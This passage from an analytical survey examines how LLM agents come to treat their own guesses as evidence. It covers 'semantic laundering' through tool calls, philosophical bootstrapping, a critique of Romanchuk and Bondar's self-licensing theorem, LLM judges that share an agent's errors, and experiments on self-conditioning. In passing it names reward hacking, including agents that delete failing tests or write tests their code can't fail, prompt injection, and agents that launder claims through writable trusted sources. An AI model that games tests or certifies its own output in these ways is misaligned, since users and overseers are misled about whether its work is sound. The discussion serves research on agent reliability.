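warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩
```

`O` is the set of observations behind `P`, and `I` is the set of inference rules that lead from them to `P`. A step increases warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. *Semantic laundering* is the paper's term for a weakly warranted proposition gaining strong warrant as it crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, even though no step added a new observation or validated rule. Under the paper's definition of warrant, that can't happen. The idea makes sense only if "strong" describes how the system treats the proposition, which seems to be the intended meaning.

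Laundering and self-referential justification overlap, but either can occur without the other. A search tool can launder an anonymous rumour that no model wrote, and a model can reread its own thought and treat it as settled without the thought ever passing through a tool.

### What the loop contributes

Three features of the basic loop make self-referential justification possible:

1. The model's output re-enters the context as input.
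2. Observations and guesses share one medium, text, so they can look exactly alike.
3. Later steps have the text but not the grounds for it.

A code sample by Romanchuk and Bondar has all three. In it, an agent's model can call a tool named `risk_expert`, described as "Assesses task risk". The function behind the tool only passes the question to a second language model. The harness appends the reply to the context with the role "tool" and prompts the agent's model to suggest an action. The reply is now where a database result would be, although no step looked up how often such tasks go wrong.

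Each of the three features can be absent. WebGPT wrote its answers from only the question and stored quotations, so it couldn't use its earlier reasoning as a source. A thermostat's control program can't write to the wire that carries the temperature reading, so a guess can't replace the reading. A summary with a link to the original test log would let an agent look up the grounds for what the summary says. An agent in a system with all three features may still avoid self-referential justification by running the tests again before it answers.

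### Can a source vouch for itself?

Philosophers have long asked whether a source of belief can provide evidence of its own reliability. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable to asking a man whether he is honest (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Circularity*). An honest man and a liar would both answer yes, so the answer would not show which he is.

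*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gave the problem its modern name. An argument is *logically* circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises. It is *epistemically* circular if the conclusion isn't among the premises, but a person has to rely on the conclusion to accept the premises. Suppose someone collects many beliefs based on sight and hearing, finds that 97% of them were true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. One of the beliefs was that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The obvious way to check this is to look, which relies on the senses again, as does looking at a photograph of the window.

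Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing what they see as long as nothing counts against it. They are then justified in accepting each premise without first proving that sight is reliable, and the conclusion follows from the premises. Requiring the proof first would start a regress, because whatever supplied the proof would need a proof of its own. But the argument can't persuade someone who really doubts the senses, since that person would doubt the premises too.

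Alston was not fully satisfied with this. In a later book, he pointed out that crystal-ball gazing could pass the same test, because if it is reliable, its track record will show that it is. An essay in *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) calls his overall position "surprisingly divided".

### The driver and her fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000 is closer to what an agent does. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, lays out her reasoning in steps like these:

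```
(a) The gauge reads "full".
(b) The tank is full.                     (she believes this because of the gauge)
(c) So the gauge is right this time.
    ... she repeats this on many days ...
(d) The gauge has been right every time.
(e) So the gauge is reliable.
```

Roxanne never puts a dipstick in the tank. She would have given a broken gauge a perfect record too. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*.

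Vogel used the example against *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge, Roxanne's eyesight and her reasoning are all reliable, so every step seems justified under reliabilism, but almost everyone thinks the conclusion is unjustified.

The two-cities agent could bootstrap in the same way. After using a rule of thumb to guess Turin's temperature from the one in Leeds, it might compare the two figures in its context, find that they differ by five degrees, and conclude that the rule is accurate. The comparison would confirm the rule even if it were wrong, because the agent used the rule to produce the Turin figure.

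Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble extends well beyond reliabilism. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, describes Cohen's example of a father and son shopping for a red table. The son worries that the table they are looking at may be white with red lights shining on it. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, and if it is red then it isn't white under red lights. Each step seems fine, but the father hasn't checked the lighting. Cohen calls the result *easy knowledge*. It threatens any theory that rejects this principle, which he labels KR:

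```
A source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable.
```

Accepting KR would solve the problem only if the principle were made stricter. As stated, it would let a person come to know both that a source is reliable and that what it reports is true at the same time, through the same circular reasoning. But if knowledge of reliability has to come first, nobody can ever start acquiring knowledge. To learn that the gauge is reliable, Roxanne would need a dipstick that she already knew was reliable, and to learn that, she would need yet another source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to an ancient sceptical puzzle called the problem of the criterion.

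Many philosophers therefore reject KR and hold that a reliable source can give knowledge before anyone has shown that it is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls this *basic justification* and cites James Van Cleve's argument that the alternative leads to widespread scepticism. On this view, Roxanne can know that her tank is full by reading a gauge she has never tested. An agent could likewise know the temperature in Leeds from a weather service that nobody has shown to be reliable. This is useful because an agent that had to verify every tool before using it would never finish a task.

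### What is wrong with Roxanne's method

Those who accept basic justification still have to explain why Roxanne can't go on to certify the gauge. Nobody in the story doubts the gauge. Roxanne doesn't know whether it works, and she doesn't seem to find out by reading it repeatedly. This counts against the suggestion that her argument fails only as a way of persuading a doubter.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, offers a better explanation: an investigation that can't count against a claim can't support it either. An investigation of `p` is *no-lose* if it meets three conditions:

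1. Beforehand, the agent has no justification for `p`.
2. The agent knows in advance that it won't end up with justification for not-`p`.
3. The agent knows in advance that if `p` is true, it will end up with justification for `p`.

In Titelbaum's illustration, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he is a ladies' man and convincing inventions if he isn't. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so he learns nothing about the jester from them, even if every story is true.

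Jonathan Weisberg's diagnosis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, is that bootstrapping involves *epistemic feedback*, where a conclusion is more probable given someone's intermediate beliefs than given the evidence that led to those beliefs. The gauge's readings alone are little evidence that the gauge works, but Roxanne's beliefs about the tank, which she got from those readings, make it look much more likely. Briesen draws on this to defend reliabilism, arguing that bootstrapping is an unreliable process because it would lead people to trust broken gauges as readily as working ones, so reliabilists needn't accept it.

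Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, places the mistake earlier. Someone who has no reason to think a source reliable shouldn't trust it about anything, so Roxanne goes wrong as soon as she believes the tank is full. Certifying the gauge only makes the mistake more obvious. On this view, an agent would go wrong when it accepts the 14 °C guess, before the figure can return.

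Romanchuk and Bondar take an even stricter view. They hold that a model's quality has no bearing on the warrant for what it writes, and that even an ideal model produces propositions, not observations. A reliabilist would disagree, because reliabilism bases warrant on the reliability of the process. The reliabilist seems to have the better case for well-known facts. A user who learns the capital of France from a model that almost never gets capitals wrong has a decent reason to believe it. But reliabilism gives no reason to be more confident in the answer after the model saves it to a file and reads it back.

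### Gettier's gap between justification and truth

A belief reached through self-referential justification can be true, which raises the question of whether it counts as knowledge. One traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Gettier showed that a belief can meet this definition without being knowledge. In his example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, because his evidence was about Jones.

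Romanchuk and Bondar describe semantic laundering as an architectural version of this problem. The comparison is loose, and bootstrapping is a closer match. Smith's evidence is good and his belief is true, but a laundered claim has weak support by definition and may well be false.

The user's position is more like Smith's. Suppose the agent has called the weather service a hundred times before, and the user has good reason to trust the agent. This time the agent guesses 14 °C and happens to be right. The user now has a true belief and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg argues that if an informant's belief falls just short of being justified, so does the belief of anyone who takes the informant's word for it. He might therefore deny that the user's belief is even justified. The same would apply to a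 parent agent that accepts a guess from a sub-agent.

### How it differs from other failures

Whether a claim is true and how it came to be accepted are separate matters. The lucky guess about Turin is true and self-justified. If the weather station in Turin had a broken thermometer that showed 20 °C, the agent's report of 20 °C would be false, but it would rest on a real tool result. Several better-known terms concern something else again:

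| Term | What it refers to | Example without self-referential justification |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | the model writes something false or made up | the model invents a temperature, and the user ignores it |
| Error propagation | later steps inherit an earlier mistake | the agent compares Leeds with the broken station's 20 °C |
| Prompt injection | someone plants instructions in text that the agent reads | a web page tells the agent to recommend a particular hotel |
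| Reward hacking | the model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend | the agent deletes a failing test |
| Multi-step reasoning | the model draws conclusions from its earlier conclusions | the agent subtracts one real reading from another |

Hallucination, error propagation and reward hacking often occur together with self-referential justification. If an agent hallucinates a temperature and then cites it as a reading, the temperature is self-justified, and the error can then propagate to other answers. An agent that gets a high score by writing a test its code can't fail is hacking its reward. The result is also self-justified if anyone takes the passing test as evidence that the code works.

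Multi-step reasoning is the hardest to separate from self-referential justification, because nearly everything an agent concludes passes through text the model wrote. Romanchuk and Bondar don't count a model's own generation as a validated rule. Read strictly, this means that a model subtracting 9 from 14 in a thought has no warrant for the result. Their general principle is only that generated text doesn't automatically preserve warrant, and this milder version is the better one to keep. An inference is not self-referential as long as its premises trace back to observations, whether it is correct and preserves their support or mistaken and loses it.

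### Five hard cases

Romanchuk and Bondar sort tools into three classes. *Observers*, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. *Computations* transform existing observations by fixed rules. *Generators*, such as language models, produce new propositions, and their results can't serve as observations. The classes are a good start, but the hard cases show that a tool's class often doesn't determine whether its result supports a claim, because the same result can support one claim and leave another self-justified.

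**A calculator run on a guessed number.** The agent uses a calculator to convert its guess of 14 °C to Fahrenheit and gets 57.2. This strongly supports the claim that 14 °C equals 57.2 °F, but the claim that it is 57.2 °F in Turin is still self-justified. The decimal place just makes it look more like a measurement. Whether a computation can serve as an observation depends on where its input came from. Romanchuk and Bondar's scheme allows it to, but only because they assume that the computation starts from observations. Their sample code rates every computation as weak, including one that converts a real reading.

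**A file the agent wrote and later reads back.** Reading the file is an observation of its contents, and it can tell the agent something new because the write may have failed or someone may have edited the file since. But if a note in the file claims that the database is slow, rereading the note is no evidence about the database. The claim is self-justified unless it can be traced back to something like a timing result. Database queries, which count as observations in the three-class scheme, have the same weakness because they may return a row the agent added earlier.

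A unit test that an agent writes for its own code is partly self-referential justification. Suppose a shop owner asks for free delivery on orders over £50. The agent misreads this as £50 or more, writes the code that way, and adds a test that expects a £50 order to ship free. The test passes. Because the computer ran the code, the result is good evidence that the code does what the agent intended, and a crash or a typing mistake would have shown up. It is no evidence that the agent understood the request, since the test repeats the misreading. If the owner had supplied the expected answer, the test could have exposed the mistake. If the agent had instead run the code first and copied its output into the test as the expected answer, the first run of the test would be close to a no-lose investigation, since it would almost certainly pass whether or not the code was correct.

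**A web page generated by another model.** The agent searches for a fact and finds a page that agrees with it, written by another model. If that model worked from a weather station's records, the claim traces back to an observation, and the agreement is real support. If the page paraphrases something the first agent published, the support is entirely self-referential. The case is harder to classify when a different model wrote the page from memory. Two models that separately recall the same thing might support each other a little, as two people would. But if they learned from much of the same text, they will often share the same mistakes, so their agreement is worth less than it seems. Such a page counts as self-referential justification to the extent that the models' errors coincide. An agent can rarely tell which kind of page it has found.

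A proof that a model finds and a proof checker accepts is not self-referential justification, even if the model wrote every line. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, so it supplies the kind of validated rule that Romanchuk and Bondar require. The model can try a thousand wrong proofs first without weakening this check, whereas an agent that keeps rewriting its code and its tests until they agree may end up with a weaker test. The checker establishes only the statement in formal notation. If the model also translated the original question into that notation, someone still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the theorem they asked about.

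## The argument that self-justification is unavoidable

An agent built on the basic loop can end up justifying its claims with its own output. In a paper posted in January 2026, Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this is unavoidable in the usual kind of agent. They call the result the Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing. *Self-licensing* means that an agent's claims help determine how much standing the system gives them. The proof has gaps, and repairing them changes the diagnosis. The problem depends on whether two sources are independent, and independence between two language models is a matter of degree.

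### The definitions

The theorem builds on the paper's account of warrant as consisting of observations and inference rules. A step is *epistemically relevant* only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule.

One claim has stronger warrant than another if it rests on the same observations plus some more, or on a stronger set of validated rules. This ranking doesn't measure how much stronger the warrant is. It also can't compare two claims that rest on different thermometers, and it doesn't account for evidence that only makes a claim somewhat more likely.

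Running a tool changes the system by adding new text to its context. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a *causal transition*, as opposed to an *epistemic transition*, which increases warrant. A tool call is only a causal transition unless the architecture provides something more. Semantic laundering treats a causal transition as an epistemic one. This is a mistake under the paper's *warrant erosion principle*, which states that generated text keeps its warrant only if the architecture guarantees it.

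### Three assumptions and six steps

The theorem assumes that:

1. The agent's output and the tools' output are propositions of one type, `P`, and the architecture treats them as interchangeable.
2. The architecture accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. The architecture gives each proposition a status, and propositions written by a model may influence that status.

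An agent may state a claim flatly (assertive status), state it with a condition attached (conditional), or decline to state it (refusal). In *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts*, Romanchuk (2026) proposes rules for this choice that depend on a statement's form and grounding, "independent of semantic truth".

In the paper's example, the agent runs on GPT-5-mini and its `risk_expert` tool runs on GPT-5.2. Suppose a company asks this agent whether to move its customer database on Friday night.

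| Step | In general | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's model writes a claim, `p1` | "Moving the database on Friday is low-risk" |
| 2 | A tool passes `p1` to a second model, which returns `p2` | `risk_expert` returns "Low risk, go ahead" |
| 3 | `p2` becomes an observation, because every tool result does | The reply enters the context as a tool result |
| 4 | The system uses `p2` to set the status of `p1` | The agent prepares to state the claim flatly |
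| 5 | `p2` belongs to `P`, so a proposition of the same type determines the status of `p1` | One model's opinion settles the standing of another's |
| 6 | `p2` came from "the same epistemic process" as `p1`, so the justification is circular | Nobody has looked at the database or at how earlier moves went |

Several corollaries follow. Replacing the second model with a stronger one doesn't remove the circularity. Using one model to judge another's output is "structurally unsound" unless the architecture separates their roles. An architecture prevents laundering if it labels model-backed tools and keeps their results out of the set of observations.

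The word "inevitable" therefore applies only to systems that fit the assumptions. Romanchuk and Bondar say that developers are not logically required to build such systems, but they consider them the dominant pattern and cite ReAct and LangChain as examples. SLRV.md's *SLRV Framework (Agent-Level Declaration)*, an unsigned set of rules for agents that builds on the paper, likewise describes laundering as preventable.

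### Gaps in the proof

Step 2 requires a tool that calls a model, and none of the three assumptions guarantees that the agent has one. The two-cities agent could satisfy all three with a weather service as its only tool, and step 2 would never happen. Romanchuk and Bondar come close to conceding this when they write that accepting every tool result as an observation becomes a problem only when some of the tools use a model to generate their results. Many agents do have such a tool, though, because they can call a sub-agent.

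Even without a second model, an agent can get its own claim back as a tool result by writing it to a file and reading the file. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026), a draft standard that has since expired, identifies this loop in a design meant to prevent laundering. Under the proposal, trusted sources sign the results they return. If an agent can write to one of those sources, it can later get its own claim back from it with a valid signature.

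Bondar checked a formal model of the design with a program that explores every state the system can reach. When agents could not influence the sources, the program explored 286 states and found no self-licensing. When agents had write access, it found a failure in three steps. The failure occurred because the source depended on the agent. Bondar's remedy is *non-interference*, which means that agents must be unable to change what a source returns. The type of tool gave no protection, since the original paper counts a database query as a legitimate observation.

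The proof's wording also becomes stronger along the way. Under the assumptions, a model's claims *may* influence a claim's status. By step 4 the system does use `p2`, and by step 5 `p2` *determines* the status. The assumptions imply only that the architecture allows a loop, not that any particular run will contain one.

Step 5 also proves too much. Its objection to `p2` is that `p2` belongs to `P`, but the paper defines observations as a subset of `P`, so the same objection would apply to a weather service's reading of 9 °C in Leeds. Only the phrase "the same epistemic process" in step 6 distinguishes a second model from a thermometer, and that phrase doesn't follow from the assumptions.

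Even if two claims do come from the same kind of process, one can support the other without circularity. A second doctor's opinion, for example, is useful if that doctor examines the patient rather than copying the first doctor's notes. In the paper's code, `risk_expert` receives only a description of the task, so the second model produces its assessment without access to the first model's view, unless the agent includes that view in the description.

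### Do working agents fit the assumptions?

The assumption of a single type is partly true. Real formats and the paper's sample code both mark tool results, but the mark doesn't show whether a model wrote the text.

The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the idea of laundering. Passing a claim through a tool can raise its standing only if the architecture trusts a tool's words more than an agent's, which means it doesn't treat the two as interchangeable. Romanchuk and Bondar illustrate the mistake with a short function that rates anything from a tool as "strong" and everything else as "weak", so it does distinguish between the two, though poorly. The assumption is probably best read as meaning that the architecture can't distinguish model-written tool results from other tool results.

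Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether Claude Opus 5 treats its own earlier messages differently from tool results. The model had to name the colour code assigned to an item or abstain, and the only code in its context was false and unsupported. When the code appeared in an earlier message marked as the model's own, Claude used it in none of 22 trials. When it appeared in a tool result, Claude used it in 14 of 24. A repeat four days later gave 0 of 24 and 7 of 24, respectively. Claude evidently treated the two differently, and in the direction that Romanchuk and Bondar fear.

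But tool results didn't always have this advantage. Bronder ran another test in which the user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text. Claude followed the ordinary text in 60 of 60 trials and the tool result in 57 of 60. In the earlier tests, the user had asked only for the record that the tool returned, which may explain some of the tool's advantage. Claude also couldn't have known that the codes were false, and following a record may have looked like the obvious way to do the task.

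Treating every tool result as an observation is a policy. In the sample code, a comment marks where laundering is supposed to occur, but no line assigns a status to the expert's reply. How much the agent relies on that reply still depends on its model.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often models make that decision badly. In one task, an agent summarised documents with help from an LLM sub-agent, and the researchers replaced a main claim in each of the sub-agent's summaries with a false one. Across 14 models, the false claim reached the final answer 40.1% of the time on average, ranging from 22.5% to 61.4%. The agents left it out in the remaining cases, though not necessarily because they doubted it.

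Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same content without a tool call, either in the user's message or under a heading for background material.

| Source of the false content | From a tool | From the user | As background |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

This is nearly the opposite of what the theorem suggests. The tool call made a great difference to the results of running code, which Romanchuk and Bondar would accept as observations, but hardly any to a report from another model, the case they worry about. The comparison is confounded, because the conditions also differed in whether the agent had tools.

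Asking models to discount tool results has a limited effect. An instruction to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of the sub-agent's false claims from 39.0% to 35.2%.

### Testimony with no weight

Most of what people know comes from *testimony*, meaning the word of someone else. People know their date of birth, for example, from parents and documents. Romanchuk and Bondar define relevance so that a statement from a model adds nothing to warrant, however reliable the model is, which means the theorem assumes this point rather than establishing it.

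SLRV.md applies the same rule to people. It classifies expert opinions, articles and technical standards as "generation", along with model output, so agents may use them as hypotheses but never as evidence. The rule is consistent, but few people could work under it, since an agent following it could not treat a radiologist's written diagnosis as evidence of a fracture.

Other accounts of warrant for AI systems are less strict. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) takes its categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which accepts reliable testimony as a source of knowledge alongside perception, inference and comparison. It classes a claim quoted directly from a tool's output as perception and a claim from an external website as testimony. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) bases a recommendation's warrant on behavioral tests. These tests measure how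 widely the support for the recommendation extends, which can range from some versions of the user's situation to circumstances beyond it.

Bondar's later draft also departs from the original definition by adding signed attestations from institutions as a third element of warrant. A statement from a medicines regulator's database then carries weight because the regulator issued it. These attestations are still testimony, though the draft applies a stricter test of who may give it.

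### What a judge's approval is worth

The corollary about judges is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose an agent's claims of a certain kind are true 60% of the time. A second model judges each claim, and it approves 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved claim is true is:

```
0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 = 0.82
```

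The approval raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.82, although the judge is a language model that made no observation and applied no validated rule.

Now suppose the judge has the same blind spots as the agent. Half the time, it interprets the question as the agent did and approves whatever the agent wrote. Otherwise, it judges as before.

```
approves true claims:   0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95
approves false claims:  0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65
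true if approved:       0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65) = 0.57 / 0.83 = 0.69
```

If the judge always shares the agent's view, it approves everything, and the probability stays at 0.6.

| How often the judge shares the agent's view | Claims approved | True if approved | True if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Half the time | 83% | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Always | 100% | 0.60 | it rejects nothing |

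The judge is a language model in every row, and only its independence from the agent changes, so the type of the judge's output can't explain the difference.

The last column matters for anyone who uses such a judge. A judge that shares the agent's errors rejects fewer claims, but its rejections are no less informative, because it rejects a claim only when it has assessed the question separately. A developer who doubts the judge's approvals may still have good reason to act on its rejections.

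Measurements suggest that real judges fall between the extremes. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A unanimous panel is still better evidence than a single judge, but far weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

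### What stronger models change

The corollary about stronger models is correct in a narrow sense, because a better model still writes text, so the type of its output doesn't change. But if an independent judge improved until it approved 99% of true claims and only 5% of false ones, its approval would raise the probability that a claim is true from 0.6 to 0.97. Capability therefore matters a good deal when the judge is independent, but much less if the stronger judge still shares the agent's mistakes.

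Stronger models may also be better at noticing when sources aren't independent. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models sets of web pages about invented facts. In one experiment, they wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citation links, so that the pages traced back to either one shared origin or two independent ones. They then counted how often a model presented the claim as established in 100 scenarios for each version.

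| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 99 |

Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers decisively with the links. Since the text was otherwise the same, these three must have been responding to independence, a distinction that Romanchuk and Bondar's types leave out. GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly everything.

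The trend doesn't hold everywhere. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) studied agents that could consult a graph neural network, a model trained on data about linked items such as papers and their citations. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and more completely when they ran on a stronger language model. In a smaller version of Yang and colleagues' search test, four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still relayed about half of the false results.

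### What the context can't show

Romanchuk and Bondar have a good reply to the calculation. A developer can work out the value of an approval only by knowing how independent the judge is, and the context usually doesn't show what the judge read or whether it had already seen the agent's opinion. The judge often has little independence anyway. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) notes that the agents in multi-agent checking systems typically run on the same model, and calls the result "self-critique with theatrics".

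A record seems to help when one exists. Jiao and colleagues gave four of the weaker models a short briefing and a correct verdict on where each claim came from. The models presented none of 400 weakly sourced claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. They could act on a judgement about independence when given one, though they had mostly failed to apply it in their own answers.

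Romanchuk and Bondar's other reply concerns audits. Suppose the database move goes badly and an investigator asks why the agent recommended it. The answer is that the expert tool rated it low-risk. If the investigator asks what observations the tool relied on, the only answer is "patterns in model weights". Testing the judge on past cases could show that its approvals are right 82% of the time, which may be enough for many decisions, but it couldn't show what this particular approval was based on. This matters in fields such as medicine, where, as Romanchuk and Bondar point out, regulators want to trace decisions back to data.

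Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a stricter impossibility result in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* that captures much of this concern. They consider an agent that improves by adding notes to its memory, with a *gate* that filters which notes are kept. For example, the agent might add a note to resend any payment that times out. This helps if the payment service dropped the payment, but does harm if the service already processed it.

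The proof uses two environments in which the model writes the same notes with the same probabilities, but every note that helps in one does harm in the other. A gate that reads only the text must behave identically in both. If the expected error starts at `e0`, which is at most one half, then after `T` steps:

```
text-only gate:   the larger of the two errors ≥ e0
grounded gate:    error in both = e0 × (1 - κμ)^T
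```

The grounded gate has access to what actually happens, for example through a test result. At each step, a helpful note turns up with probability `μ` and removes a share `κ` of the remaining error. With a starting error of 0.4, `μ` = 0.2 and `κ` = 0.5, the grounded gate reduces the error to 0.14 in ten steps. No text-only gate can reduce the error in both environments, even with unlimited ability to process text.

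This proves the claim about stronger models, but only as a worst-case result. If most payment services drop timed-out payments, and the judge learned this in training, its advice will help more often than it hurts. Chen and colleagues also exempt cases where an answer can be verified from the text alone, as with a fully checkable proof. Their theorem depends on what information the judge has, so a human who read only the transcript would fail in the same way.

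### A version of the theorem that holds

Romanchuk and Bondar describe their result as "architectural, not empirical" and report no experiments. A deduction doesn't need any, but whether common agents fit its assumptions depends on how actual software works. On that point, they offer citations and code they wrote themselves to represent such agents. No reply to the proof seems to have been published by December 2026. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) cites the paper and studies a related problem, in which a claim loses its "unverified" label as it passes through an agent system.

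A weaker theorem does hold, and it needs only two premises:

1. A tool sometimes returns an independent judgement and sometimes an echo of the agent's own view.
2. The agent's context is identical in both cases.

The agent must then give both results the same weight, so it will misjudge at least one of them. In the judge example, a belief of 0.82 is right for an independent approval but much too high for an echo, while 0.6 is right for an echo but too low for an independent approval. A more careful prompt or a stronger model can't distinguish the two, because the context is the same in both cases.

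This makes errors about individual claims unavoidable, but the agent could still avoid overconfidence on average. If it knew that the judge echoed its view half the time, it could use a confidence of 0.69, the figure in the middle row of the table. That would be too high for every echo and too low for every independent approval. To know that rate, someone would first have to measure how often models approve their own mistakes.

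## How models treat their own earlier output

Researchers have tested how models respond to their own mistakes by planting errors in their histories, moving the same error from a model's message to a user's, and giving finished work to a fresh run of the model for review. Models that answer without reasoning first make more mistakes when their history contains mistakes, and they often fail to correct an error in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Training a model to reason before it answers removes most of both effects in controlled tests, but earlier answers still mislead such models in ordinary conversations.

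### The baseline: independent mistakes

Long tasks would often go wrong even if a model's mistakes had no effect on its later steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

```
chance of t correct steps in a row:      p^t              0.99^100 = 0.37
steps completed with probability s:      ln(s) / ln(p)    ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = 69
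```

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the second formula to show how much small improvements matter. An agent with 99% accuracy has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 693. Both formulas assume that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

A low success rate on long tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model's own text misleads it. A better test is whether accuracy per step falls as mistakes accumulate in the context.

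### Running totals with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives a number between −99 and 99 for each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. The model needs no outside knowledge or plan, because each message specifies what to add next.

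The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95% would do equally badly, but accuracy here started near 100% and kept falling.

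The researchers scored each change in the total separately, so carrying a wrong total forward doesn't explain the decline. A model that wrongly reported 61 after "coach" would still get credit for a change of −3 after "doubt".

Longer contexts can lower accuracy by themselves, so the researchers needed to separate the effects of length and past mistakes. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was about equally long in each version, so any further loss of accuracy had to come from the wrong answers.

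Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Larger models lost less accuracy, and three with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models, and accuracy kept falling as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*.

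They suggest the effect comes from the ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. Developers first train a language model to continue text in a likely way, and the likely continuation of a transcript full of bad arithmetic is more bad arithmetic. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which may be why size didn't help.

The effect probably also occurs outside toy arithmetic problems, although the evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. The researchers read annotated records of failed agent runs, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. The ALFWorld figure is consistent with what Yao and colleagues saw in ReAct, which often repeated its own failed commands. But these labels are subjective,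 and nobody reran the failed tasks with the mistakes removed.

### Self-checks, shorter histories and reasoning

Asking models to check their own work didn't eliminate self-conditioning. In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their last total on every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Thinking versions of Qwen3 gained almost nothing. They often failed to check correctly, sometimes because they made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

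Shortening the history worked better. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could read only its most recent turns, and shorter windows helped more. But this remedy suits the task unusually well, because each total depends only on the one before it. An agent fixing a bug may need a result from fifty steps earlier. MiniMax's M2 did much worse at web searches when the harness dropped its earlier reasoning.

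Turning on thinking in Qwen3 models, so that they reasoned before each answer, removed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The kind of reasoning seems to matter, since Gemma3 models that were only told to think step by step still got worse as errors accumulated.

The researchers offer two explanations for Qwen3's result. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers over likely continuations. The program also removed each turn's reasoning from the history, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing Qwen3 with Gemma3 doesn't help either, because Gemma3's history contained flawed reasoning as well as wrong answers. The researchers had to include reasoning in that history because Gemma3 stopped reasoning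 when it contained only answers.

### A counter that the model copies from itself

Self-conditioning makes new mistakes more likely, but a model can also carry a single old mistake forward without making any new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, with thinking turned off. The model processed a ledger one record at a time and began each line with the number of records so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

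Serval then changed one of the model's own lines so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. All the records needed for a recount were still in the context. When Serval put the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

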